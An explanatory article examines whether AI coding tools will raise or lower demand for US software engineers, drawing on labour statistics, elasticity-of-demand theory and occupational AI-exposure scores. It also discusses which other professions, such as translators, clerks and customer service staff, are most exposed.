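# Will AI raise or lower demand for software engineers, and which professions are most exposed?

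## What is being asked, and how software jobs are counted

Software engineers, also called developers, design, build, test and maintain computer programs. The United States has between 1.7 million and 2.5 million of them, depending on the source. Their median pay was $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and economists, employers and students disagree about whether this will increase or reduce paid work for engineers. The answer also matters for other office workers. Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied programming in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) because they expected any effect of AI on jobs to appear there first.

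People who argue about AI's effect on software jobs are often answering different questions. Some are asking about productivity, meaning whether each engineer produces more with AI. Others are asking about labour demand, meaning whether employers want more or fewer engineers at a given wage. A third question is who gets hired, and in particular whether employers still take on people at the start of their careers.

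These questions can have different answers. Suppose AI doubles what an engineer finishes in a week. A bank with a fixed list of software projects could manage with half its engineers, while a company with a backlog of products it could never afford to build might hire more. The Boston University economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, estimates that US software output per developer, adjusted for prices, rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, and the number of developers grew over the same period. Most of those years came before AI coding tools, so the pattern may not hold for the next ten years, but it shows that employers don't necessarily need fewer engineers when each one produces more.

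Total demand and the mix of people hired can also change independently. An employer that replaces every departing junior with a senior stops hiring graduates but keeps the same headcount. Crane and Soto treat total demand as the first-order question and separate it from research on the age mix, because the number of young workers can fall relative to older ones whether an occupation is growing or shrinking.

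### Headcount, hires, vacancies and pay

Researchers can't observe labour demand directly, so they infer it from several measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* gives the standard US definitions. Employment, or headcount, is the number of people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Hires are all additions to the payroll during the month. Separations are all departures during the month: quits, layoffs and discharges, and other departures such as retirements. A vacancy is a specific position that is open on the last business day of the month, with work that could start within 30 days and an employer recruiting from outside. A count of job adverts would also include adverts that a company leaves online only to collect CVs, which are not vacancies under this definition.

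Headcount is a stock and hires are a flow, and the stock is much larger. Take an imaginary company that starts the year with 1,000 engineers:

| | Hires | Departures | Headcount at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 120 | 100 | 1,020 |
| Hiring falls by a third | 80 | 100 | 980 |
| Hiring falls by a third and fewer people quit | 80 | 80 | 1,000 |

A one-third cut in hiring leaves headcount 2% below where it started. The last row, where headcount does not change, is probably more realistic, because engineers quit less when other companies are not hiring. If the 40 missing hires were the company's whole annual intake of graduates, it would hire no graduates that year even though its headcount stayed stable.

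*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), a newsletter report based on a commercial database of career histories, puts US hires of software engineers at about 113,000 between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Yet Bessen reports a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026. The two figures can both be right. The drop of 126,000 hires a year equals about 5% of Bessen's total, and many of the missing hires were probably moves between employers, which don't change the national headcount.

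The number of vacancies can rise even if employers don't want more engineers. A position that takes six months to fill appears in six monthly counts, so openings can increase simply because employers have become choosier. Rachitsky finds that engineering openings rose 44% from January 2024 while hires fell 17%, and concludes that good engineers have become harder to hire. That may be right, but his figures for openings cover technology companies worldwide, while those for hires cover only the United States.

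Pay should rise relative to other occupations when employers compete for scarce engineers. But average pay also depends on the mix of junior and senior employees. A team of ten juniors earning $90,000 each and ten seniors earning $190,000 each averages $140,000. If five juniors leave and the company does not replace them, the average rises to about $157,000 even though nobody got a raise. The wage figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) also exclude overtime and nonproduction bonuses, so they miss some changes in what companies pay.

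The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job openings, hires and separations breaks down its figures by industry, region, ownership and size of establishment, but not by occupation, so it does not show how many software engineers US employers hired or laid off each month. Industry figures are a poor substitute. According to the bureau, only 10% of developers work for software publishers, while 29% work in computer systems design, which is largely contract work for other businesses, and 11% work in finance and insurance. Crane and Soto point out that computer systems design is not even part of the "information" sector, which people often use as a stand-in for the tech industry. Researchers studying hiring by occupation therefore use private payroll records, career profiles and job adverts.

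### Programmers and developers

US statistics divide people who write software among several occupations, and the two that matter most, programmers and developers, have moved in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes a programmer as someone who turns designs by developers and engineers into instructions a computer can follow. A developer works out what users need, designs the software and keeps it running. The bureau adds that these duties overlap in some businesses.

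In practice, the jobs of programmers and developers overlap a great deal. Crane and Soto found that the government's list of developers' tasks suggests they do only a little coding, whereas developers' own accounts of their duties describe hands-on coding. So the two job titles don't reliably separate people whose work AI can do from people whose work it can't.

In 2000 there were 689,000 full-time programmers and 707,000 full-time developers, according to the *Employed full time* series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1,714,000 developers. The number of programmers had fallen 38% before any AI coding assistant was in wide use, while the number of developers had more than doubled. Some of this shift was surely the same work under a newer title.

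So a headline about "programming jobs" can suggest growth or decline, depending on whether it counts programmers or developers. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025), a *Fortune* article, reported that programmer employment had dropped 27.5% since about 2023, to its lowest level since 1980. Vice noted that developer jobs fell by only 0.3% over the same two years. Bessen's record figure of 2.5 million developers came a year later.

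The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. FRED shows 387,000 full-time programmers in 2021, 422,000 in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. The occupation shrank by 17% from 2022 to 2025, which looks like a sharp break, but by only 9% from 2021, or about 2.3% a year, close to its pace of 2.5% a year between 2000 and 2019. Year-to-year swings of this size in a small occupation are partly sampling noise, so a single year makes a weak baseline.

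Even the level is uncertain, because the government counts workers in two ways. One survey goes to employers and the other to households:

| Occupation | Employers' count, May 2025 | Household count, 2025 average (includes the unemployed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | 389,000 |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | 2,330,000 |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 186,740 | 77,000 |
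| Web developers | 70,190 | 74,000 |

The household figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* show four times as many programmers as the employer survey does, and fewer than half as many testers. Unemployment explains almost none of the gap in programmers, since only 8,000 of the 389,000 were out of work. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but the Bureau estimates that they held just 6% of programmer jobs in 2024. Most of the gap must come from people who describe their own job as programming but evidently appear under another title in their employer's records.

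The employer survey has the larger sample, about 1.1 million establishments, but it is slow. To produce the May 2025 figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. A sudden change in how companies staff their software teams would therefore take years to show up in full. The household survey is monthly and shows changes sooner, but its estimates are noisier.

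Crane and Soto avoid the problem of job titles by pooling every occupation in which programming is an important skill. Their "coders" include programmers (0.29% of US employment in 2022), developers (1.37%), database administrators, web developers, computer scientists and some physical scientists. Together they make up about 3.7% of employment. When a company retitles a programmer as a developer, the number of coders stays the same.

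### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, appeared in 2021. It worked like autocomplete, proposing the next few lines as a programmer typed, which the programmer could accept or ignore. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. An engineer could describe a problem in ordinary English and get back an explanation of an error or a block of code to paste into a program. With both tools, a person still assembled the software piece by piece.

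Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began to spread in 2025. An engineer gives the agent a whole task, such as adding a payment option to a website. The agent reads and changes the existing files, runs the program, corrects its own errors and returns the finished work for review. Much of the engineer's job becomes specifying the task and checking the result.

Developers have adopted AI tools quickly. The share using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% a year later, according to *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), a review of past annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. By May–July 2026, 90% of professional developers were using coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% were using them daily, according to a survey of more than 15,000 of them worldwide by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software. Stack Overflow's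 *Agents on a leash* (2026) shows lower use, with 40% of developers reporting that they used agents at work daily in April 2026. Among all its respondents, daily use rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in 2026.

A gap of a few weeks can't explain the difference between 68% and 40%. Differences in who answered probably explain more of it. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's annual survey is not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. It also cautions that the question about AI tools changed in 2026, which makes it risky to extend the earlier trend line. Even by the lower figure, a tool that few developers used daily in 2025 had become routine for a large minority within about a year.

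This history makes it hard to choose which period to study when measuring AI's effect on jobs. A study with data up to 2024 mainly covers autocomplete and chat, and provides little evidence about agents. The starting date is also unclear. Crane and Soto use November 2022, reasoning that most managers probably became aware of the technology then, but they acknowledge that Copilot was available earlier and that later models were much better at coding.

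### What else happened in 2022

November 2022 is an awkward date, because the market for software engineers was already turning for other reasons.

In 2020 and 2021, shopping, office work and entertainment moved online, and technology companies hired at a pace they could not sustain. Hires peaked in 2022 as this pandemic boom ended, so any comparison that starts that year will show a steep fall, some of which would have come without AI.

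The Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Young software companies often run at a loss for years on investors' money, and they have to cut back when that money becomes more expensive. The rate increases began only months before ChatGPT appeared and heavily affected the industries where engineers work, so they could produce much the same drop in hiring as AI would.

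The tax treatment of research spending changed in the same year. Until then, a US company could deduct the full cost of developing software, including engineers' salaries, in the year it spent the money. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad, and for domestic work it could claim only a tenth in the first year. A start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in engineers' salaries, which would previously have had no taxable profit, now had $900,000 of it and no cash left from its sales to pay the tax. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so the cause of a recovery in hiring after that date is also ambiguous.

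The effect of the tax change is the hardest of the three to separate from that of AI. A slump or a rise in interest rates affects a company's accountants and salespeople as well as its engineers, so a researcher can remove part of the effect by comparing engineers with their colleagues. That comparison would not remove the effect of the tax change, because the change raised the cost of software development in particular.

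## Economic theory: when cheaper software means more engineers and when it means fewer

If AI makes engineers more productive and software cheaper, the effect on engineers' work depends largely on how much more software customers buy. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Engineers gain work if customers buy much more software and lose work if they buy only a little more.

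### The basic calculation

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the result for cloth, and the same steps work for software. Suppose engineers' wages are the only cost of making software, and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. If AI multiplies each engineer's output by a, a unit of software takes 1/a as much labour as before, and its price falls to 1/a of the old one. With an elasticity of e, customers then buy a^e times as much software. Dividing the amount of software by output per engineer gives the new level of employment as a multiple of the old:

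employment = a^e ÷ a = a^(e − 1)

If productivity rises by 50% (a = 1.5) and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 84% more software and employment rises by about 22%. With the same productivity gain but an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 22% more, and employment falls by about 18%.

The break-even elasticity is exactly 1. In this model, all the money customers spend goes to engineers, so at a given wage employment rises only if total spending on software rises. A price cut increases total spending when the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it when the elasticity is below 1. Faster progress increases the size of the gain or loss. If productivity doubles, employment rises 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls 29% at an elasticity of 0.5. Bessen concludes that you can't tell from how fast a technology advances whether it will destroy jobs.

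Real software has other costs, such as servers, sales staff and the AI tools themselves. Suppose engineers account for $60 of the price of a $100 product. A 1% productivity gain then lowers the price by only about 0.6%, employment is proportional to a^(0.6e − 1), and the break-even elasticity rises to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At an elasticity of 1.5, the 50% productivity gain that previously added 22% to employment now reduces it by about 4%. This is slightly optimistic, because engineers' share of the price shrinks as they become more productive. If the other $40 stays fixed, the price falls to $80, sales rise 40%, and employment falls about 7%.

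A company with few competitors might not cut its price. If it keeps the savings as profit and sells the same amount, a 50% productivity gain eliminates a third of its engineering jobs.

The elasticity also depends on how long customers have had to respond. Crane and Soto think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Engineers could therefore lose work for some years and gain it back later.

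### The Jevons paradox

People who expect more engineering jobs often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he observed that as steam engines became more fuel-efficient, total coal consumption rose. Cheaper steam power had become worth using where it had been too expensive before. They expect engineers' time to follow the same pattern, with each program taking less of it but the total rising.

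Jevons' paradox is the case where the elasticity of demand is above 1. Jevons showed that this can happen with coal, but not that it happens with software. In farming, mechanisation wiped out most jobs because people eat a roughly fixed number of calories, as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They believe software is more like coal than food. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, also thinks total employment may rise, but he warns that the paradox "does not promise comfort" because some current developers would still lose their jobs.

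Another weakness of the comparison with coal is that a more efficient steam engine still burned coal, whereas non-engineers might produce the additional software. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj expects far more software engineering than ever before, much of it done by users who ask an AI system for a tool that only they will use. Such a tool needs no documentation, sales team or customer support.

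Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. They recall that the older programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL raised hopes that ordinary people would write their own software, and argue that the real barrier is skilled judgement rather than syntax. The history is fairly weak evidence about agents, since people still had to learn to write code to use those languages. The point about judgement is stronger, at least for software that a business depends on.

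### Has demand for software been elastic?

Bessen finds that the number of US developers has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer grew 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022, while real software output grew about 9.3% a year. If output grows faster than output per developer, the number of developers has to rise.

The essay does not say which years the 9.3% covers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* (2026), the official measure of price-adjusted US business investment in software, grew 9.3% a year between 2003 and 2025 and 8.3% a year between 2022 and 2025. Bessen's figure therefore most likely covers the whole period since 2003, and it should not be compared with the 6.0%, which covers only recent years.

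Nor does he name the price index behind "real" output. The likeliest candidate is the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) for software. The official series and Bessen's productivity estimates together give this picture:

| Average change per year | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real software investment | +9.5% | +8.3% |
| Software prices | −1.9% | −0.4% |
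| Output per developer (Bessen) | +3.9% | +6.0% |
| Implied number of developers | about +5% | about +2% |

The last row, which assumes that Bessen's measure of output moves like the official one, suggests that growth in the number of developers slowed by more than half just as their productivity began to grow faster. If demand were elastic and nothing else had changed, the number of developers should have grown faster too. Much else changed in 2022, including interest rates and the tax treatment of software, so the slowdown doesn't refute Bessen. But it is hard to argue that AI has created jobs for developers since then.

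The rise of 400,000 also depends on its end date. Bessen's count of 2.5 million is for a single month, February 2026, so the rise implies about 2.1 million in late 2022. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show an average of about 2.25 million employed developers in 2025, which would make the increase by then closer to 150,000.

A larger problem is that these figures don't measure elasticity. Before 2022, software prices fell 1.9% a year and purchases rose 9.5% a year. If the price cuts had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 5, which is hard to believe. Smartphones, cloud computing and the spread of the internet would have raised demand for software even at constant prices. Output can therefore outgrow productivity for decades even if customers barely respond to price. Bessen's argument is broader than the formula, since he also credits technology with better quality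 and new products, but it doesn't establish how much more software people would buy just because AI made it cheaper to write.

The official price index may be wrong. Fleming (2024) estimates that official statistics understated the decline in software prices by 4.4 percentage points over 2015 to 2021. Correcting this would raise measured growth in real output and in output per developer by the same amount. The number of developers would not change, but the implied elasticity would fall from 5 to a more plausible value.

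### Cloth and bank tellers

Even if demand for software is elastic today, it may not remain so. In US cotton textiles, labour productivity rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer led them to buy much more. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of the later losses.

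Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He calls these estimates very rough, but the direction is the same in all three industries.

He argues that people have many possible uses for a product and buy it for every use that is worth more than the price. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to them, and curtains are worth less. When cloth is expensive, most uses are not worth the price, so a price cut adds many new ones. Once cloth is cheap, people already buy it for most uses, so a further cut adds few.

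Imagine a kind of software with 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. An engineer costs $100 a day, and the price just covers the engineer's time:

| Price | Uses worth paying for | Days of work per use | Total days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| $50 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| $20 | 80 | 0.2 | 16 |
| $5 | 95 | 0.05 | 4.75 |

As engineers become more productive, the total amount of work rises until the price falls to $50, and then it shrinks. Customers' tastes stay the same throughout.

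Nobody knows where software is on this curve. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is far from saturated. They note that a modern car runs about 100 million lines of code, and that people now use AI to make one-off tools that were never worth building before. They are more cautious about consumer apps, which compete for limited attention, but they think businesses have many more processes left to turn into software.

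The century or more that textiles took to reach their peak is a poor guide to how long software will take, because demand is met once the price falls far enough, whether that happens quickly or slowly. Productivity in cotton grew about 3% a year for most of the nineteenth century, and a technology that improves faster would meet the remaining demand sooner. Bessen limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI could cut costs quickly enough to saturate markets that are growing today.

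The same reasoning applies to other professions, and some look more likely to lose jobs than software engineering. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, for example, however cheap accounting becomes. Bessen warns in a 2026 essay that occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs, though he doesn't name them.

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation, and *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) made the example well known. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over much of the cash handling but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into sales and customer service. The number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as ATMs spread, according to Conversable Economist's (2015) summary of Bessen's data.

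The essayist David Oks objects that this explanation is incomplete, Fortune (2026) reports. The ATM took over one of the teller's tasks inside the branch, but once people could deposit cheques and send money by phone, they had less reason to visit one. Teller jobs fell 15% between 2022 and 2023 alone, according to a University of Michigan account of the ATM.

Something similar has already happened to a few online companies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow. Both laid off workers after people began taking their questions to AI systems. An engineer whose employer sells such a product can lose a job even if AI is no good at engineering.

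### More projects, different people or fewer hours

The elasticity formula treats engineers as interchangeable. Inside a company, AI can also move work from one group to another. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, who study large companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, use an accounting identity that separates the possibilities. The labour a company needs from a group, such as its junior engineers, equals the company's total software tasks, times the group's share of them, divided by the tasks each worker in the group completes. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

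change in labour = change in scale + reallocation of tasks − change in productivity

Suppose a company has 40 junior and 60 senior engineers, all equally productive. After adopting AI, it takes on 20% more software work, and everyone becomes 25% more productive. Seniors also use AI to do tasks they used to hand to juniors, so the juniors' share of the work falls from 40% to 30%. For the juniors, the three terms, in logarithms, are +0.18 for more work, −0.29 for a smaller share of it and −0.22 for higher productivity. They add up to −0.33, or a 28% fall. The company now needs 29 juniors and 67 seniors, only 4% fewer engineers in total.

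The scale term depends on the elasticity of demand, e. If the company passes its savings on to customers, scale grows by e times the productivity gain. A single company may face a higher elasticity than the whole market, because a lower price also attracts its rivals' customers. Its engineers could then gain work that engineers elsewhere lose.

Raymond and Dillon can observe only the left side of the identity, which is employment and hiring in each group. They have no measure of total tasks, how a company divides them, or productivity, so many combinations of the three could explain a fall in junior jobs. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same company removes the effect of total tasks, which is the same for both. They find that junior hiring in code-heavy roles fell relative to senior hiring, which must be due to reallocation, productivity or both.

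The productivity term can be negative if engineers spend more time checking and repairing AI-written code than they save by using it. Managers may also cut hiring because they expect AI to raise productivity, before it has done so.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

The number of jobs at stake depends on how far productivity can rise. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, designing and coding it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has reduced the work of designing and coding but left the other two parts largely unchanged.

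If AI can't speed up half of an engineer's work, output per engineer can at most double, even if the other half takes no time. Making the other half twice as fast raises output by a third, and making it ten times as fast raises it by 82%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The limit depends heavily on the share of work that AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. Eliminating coding would multiply output by 1.1 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. Raymond and Dillon estimate that coding made up 47% of software engineers' duties, based on job descriptions for positions that started before Copilot's launch. That share gives a limit of about 1.9.

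Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on Demirer and colleagues, who found that developers using agents wrote about eight times as much code but published only 30% more releases. We would expect this result if writing code had been roughly a quarter of the work, though developers may also have put more into each release.

A limit on productivity does not protect jobs by itself. If output per engineer doubles and customers buy no more software than before, half the engineers are no longer needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore also depends on elastic demand.

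Agents may take over the other layers too. The boundary is already unclear for testing and debugging. Narayanan and Kapoor count testing as part of delivery, but Raymond and Dillon place both tasks in Copilot's core domain, and agents now run and correct their own code. If the share of work untouched by AI fell from 50% to 20%, the limit on output would rise from two times the original level to five.

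Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make more of the decisions over time, but they argue that people will move on to harder ones. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, so can its competitors, so people turn to decisions that still give an advantage. This argument requires that there continue to be decisions people make better than AI does, and they offer no strong reason to expect this beyond the growing complexity of software.

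Their case about delivery is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI remaining unreliable. Society can use law, liability and professional norms to require that a person answers for the software. But such a rule doesn't determine how many people are employed. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting, but one crane operator also does the work of many labourers.

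If software needs no human labour, no engineers are employed, however much software people buy. The formula a^(e − 1) doesn't cover this case. With an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts that employment keeps rising with productivity and never falls to zero. Bessen acknowledges that demand no longer affects employment if machines replace people completely, but he considers that rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Oks, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes, is less reassured by history and sees no clear reason why fully automated organisations would need people.

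Engineers could lose most of their work well before that point. Employment stays constant only if the amount of software customers buy grows as much as output per engineer. If people still do a twentieth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, each engineer can produce twenty times as much, so customers would have to buy twenty times as much software. Real US software investment took 22 years to grow sevenfold.

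## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

How much AI can raise productivity depends on how much of the work it can do. Economists have tried to estimate this share for every occupation by judging which of its tasks AI can speed up and averaging the results into an exposure score.

An exposure score measures how much a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do, or with what people use it for. It is not the probability that someone will lose the job. Researchers studying AI and employment usually compare highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so if a score ranks the wrong occupations highest, they will look for job losses in the wrong occupations.

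### From a task list to a score

Most US scores start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that breaks occupations into short task descriptions. One of a computer systems engineer's tasks, for example, is to monitor a system for potential problems. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

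For each task, they asked whether access to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed by at least half. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. A task then counts as:

- 1 if the model alone is enough
- 0.5 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, such as a tool for retrieving information or processing images
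- 0 otherwise

If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model alone can halve the time for 8 of them and could do so for another 6 with extra software, the score is (8 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.55. A task counts in full if a model alone can halve the time it takes, even if a person still has to do the rest, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do 55% of the job.

The average also depends on how researchers weight the tasks. In their main scores, Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O\*NET lists as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the 8 directly exposed tasks are all supplemental and the other 12 are core, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.44.

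The weight of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a judgement, meant to reflect the further investment required. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tested how changing this weight affects the number of US workers whose occupations score above 0.5. The number is 5.5 million if these tasks get no weight, 36.2 million at half weight and 74.1 million at full weight. They argue that no data can settle the choice, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. Still, AI products now come with web search and image recognition built in, so a half weight fixed in 2023 is probably too low for some office tasks.

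Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People and GPT-4 put a task in the same class about 66% of the time. Most of the human raters did not know which occupations the activities they rated belonged to, which may help explain why animal scientists ranked among the five most exposed occupations.

### Measures of actual use

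Even if the raters are right about what AI could do, people may not use it that way. AI companies can see what their customers use it for, and since February 2025 Anthropic has published data on the use of its Claude models in the Anthropic Economic Index. To keep users' conversations private from human readers, a copy of Claude reads them and matches each one to an O\*NET task. Crane and Soto point out that in the first release, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of queries but only 3.4% of the workforce.

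The index separates automating use from complementing use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further input, or if the user only asks for corrections. In complementing use, the user stays more involved in the work.

These labels describe how someone worked with Claude and don't measure the effect on jobs. An engineer who tells an agent to fix ten bugs has automated ten tasks, but may use the time saved to build something else. The way people delegate also depends on the product. According to the June report, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

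*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines the usage data with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues into a measure called "observed exposure". A task counts only if it was rated at least partly feasible for AI and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. It counts as 1 if AI use for the task is fully automated and 0.5 if AI complements a worker. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by how much time Claude estimates each one takes.

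Suppose 6 of the 14 feasible tasks in the example above appear often enough in Claude traffic to count. People automate 2 of them and use Claude as a complement for the other 4. If all 20 tasks take equal time, observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.20, compared with a theoretical score of 0.55.

Real occupations show a similar gap. Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical score of 94% and an observed score of 33%. The 61-point difference doesn't measure how much of the work is untouched by AI, because the observed score gives only half weight to use that complements workers, and Anthropic can't see work done with ChatGPT or other companies' tools.

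*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft data from a different kind of user. It analyses 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and separates what the user was trying to do from what the chatbot did. For example, when someone asks for help with a computer fault, the user is solving a technical problem and the chatbot is doing the work of a support adviser.

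An activity adds to an occupation's Copilot score if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. It adds more if the chatbot usually completes the task and can handle a broad share of that kind of work. Because many occupations share the same activities, a request to edit a letter counts towards every job that involves editing. This makes the scores less dependent on who uses Copilot, but an occupation can score highly even if none of its members has used it. Crane and Soto suspect that the data mostly reflect people looking for information, since Copilot was part of a search engine.

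People employed by AI companies worked on all of these measures. Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin, three of the four people who wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, were at OpenAI. Massenkoff and McCrory published their work through Anthropic, and Tomlinson and colleagues all worked at Microsoft. These companies benefit from evidence that AI is useful in many jobs, but less obviously from evidence that it replaces workers. The scores are public, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic or Microsoft classified the private conversations used to produce them.

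### Which occupations rank highest

The measures use different scales, so it makes more sense to compare their rankings than their numbers:

| Measure | Basis | Highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | What AI could speed up, judged in 2023 | Survey researchers; writers and authors; interpreters and translators; public relations specialists; animal scientists |
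| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | The same | Mathematicians; blockchain engineers; court reporters; proofreaders; correspondence clerks |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Use of Claude at work | Computer programmers; customer service representatives; data entry keyers |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Use of Bing Copilot in 2024 | Among the highest: interpreters and translators; writers and authors; mathematicians; sales and customer service representatives |

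Programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Software developers are missing from the table, probably as much because O\*NET's task list understates how much they code as because of the work itself. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the 2023 ratings underestimated AI's relevance to developers. In their data, computer occupations score 0.29, below media and communication workers at 0.38 and information and record clerks at 0.33. Those data come from a free consumer chatbot, whose users probably included fewer people writing code than Claude's did.

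Customer service and clerical work score highly for both theoretical and observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory find that businesses that connect Claude to their own software increasingly use it for the main tasks of customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%. Office and administrative work as a whole has a theoretical score of 90%, almost as high as computing. Secretaries and financial clerks score lower in the Copilot data, at 0.24 each.

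Writers and translators are near the top of both the human ratings and the Copilot scores. Translators' exposure depends little on extra software, because the human raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time translators need for about three-quarters of their tasks.

Scores for finance occupations depend more on how tasks that need extra software are counted. Tax preparers reach the maximum score in the human ratings, and accountants and auditors reach it in GPT-4's ratings, but only when those tasks count in full. Massenkoff and McCrory list financial analysts among the most exposed occupations based on actual AI use.

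Exposure scores for legal work depend heavily on the measure. Lawyers and judges score 0.17 in the Copilot data. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals in US statistics, score 0.06, the same as construction helpers. Yet paralegals score 0.86 in the index that Mouchel and colleagues released in November 2026, up from 0.53 in the GPT-4 ratings of 2023. The low Copilot scores are weak evidence that legal work is safe, because lawyers often rely on specialised legal services and a general chatbot's records would miss much of their AI use.

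### How far the measures agree

Crane and Soto compared the theoretical ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with data on Claude use from the first release of the Anthropic Economic Index. For each measure, they selected the most exposed occupations, covering about a fifth of US private employment. Occupations with 10.0% of all workers were in the top group on both measures. Another 9.9% of workers were in it only on the theoretical ratings, and 8.8% only on Claude use. The measures therefore disagree about roughly half of the most exposed fifth. If they were unrelated, the overlap would be just under 4%, so they are related, but a study could follow quite different people depending on which one it used.

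The choice of measure hardly matters for coders. The theoretical ratings put 99.5% of them in the top exposure group and the Claude data put 98.2% there, compared with 17–18% of other workers. The 99.5% figure is the more independent confirmation, because Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of the Claude data. This problem is therefore much less serious for research on software engineers than for research on other white-collar workers.

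Measures of exposure can correlate highly overall but agree far less about which desk jobs are most exposed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well an AI system could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Across all occupations, its scores have a correlation of about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but this falls to about 0.4 once physical tasks are excluded. Much of the agreement must come from the easy judgement that a chatbot can't do manual work.

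The measures are also not independent. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) cautions that when two scores both use O\*NET data, their agreement doesn't count as agreement between wholly separate sources. Observed exposure is tied even more closely to the 2023 ratings, which it uses as a filter.

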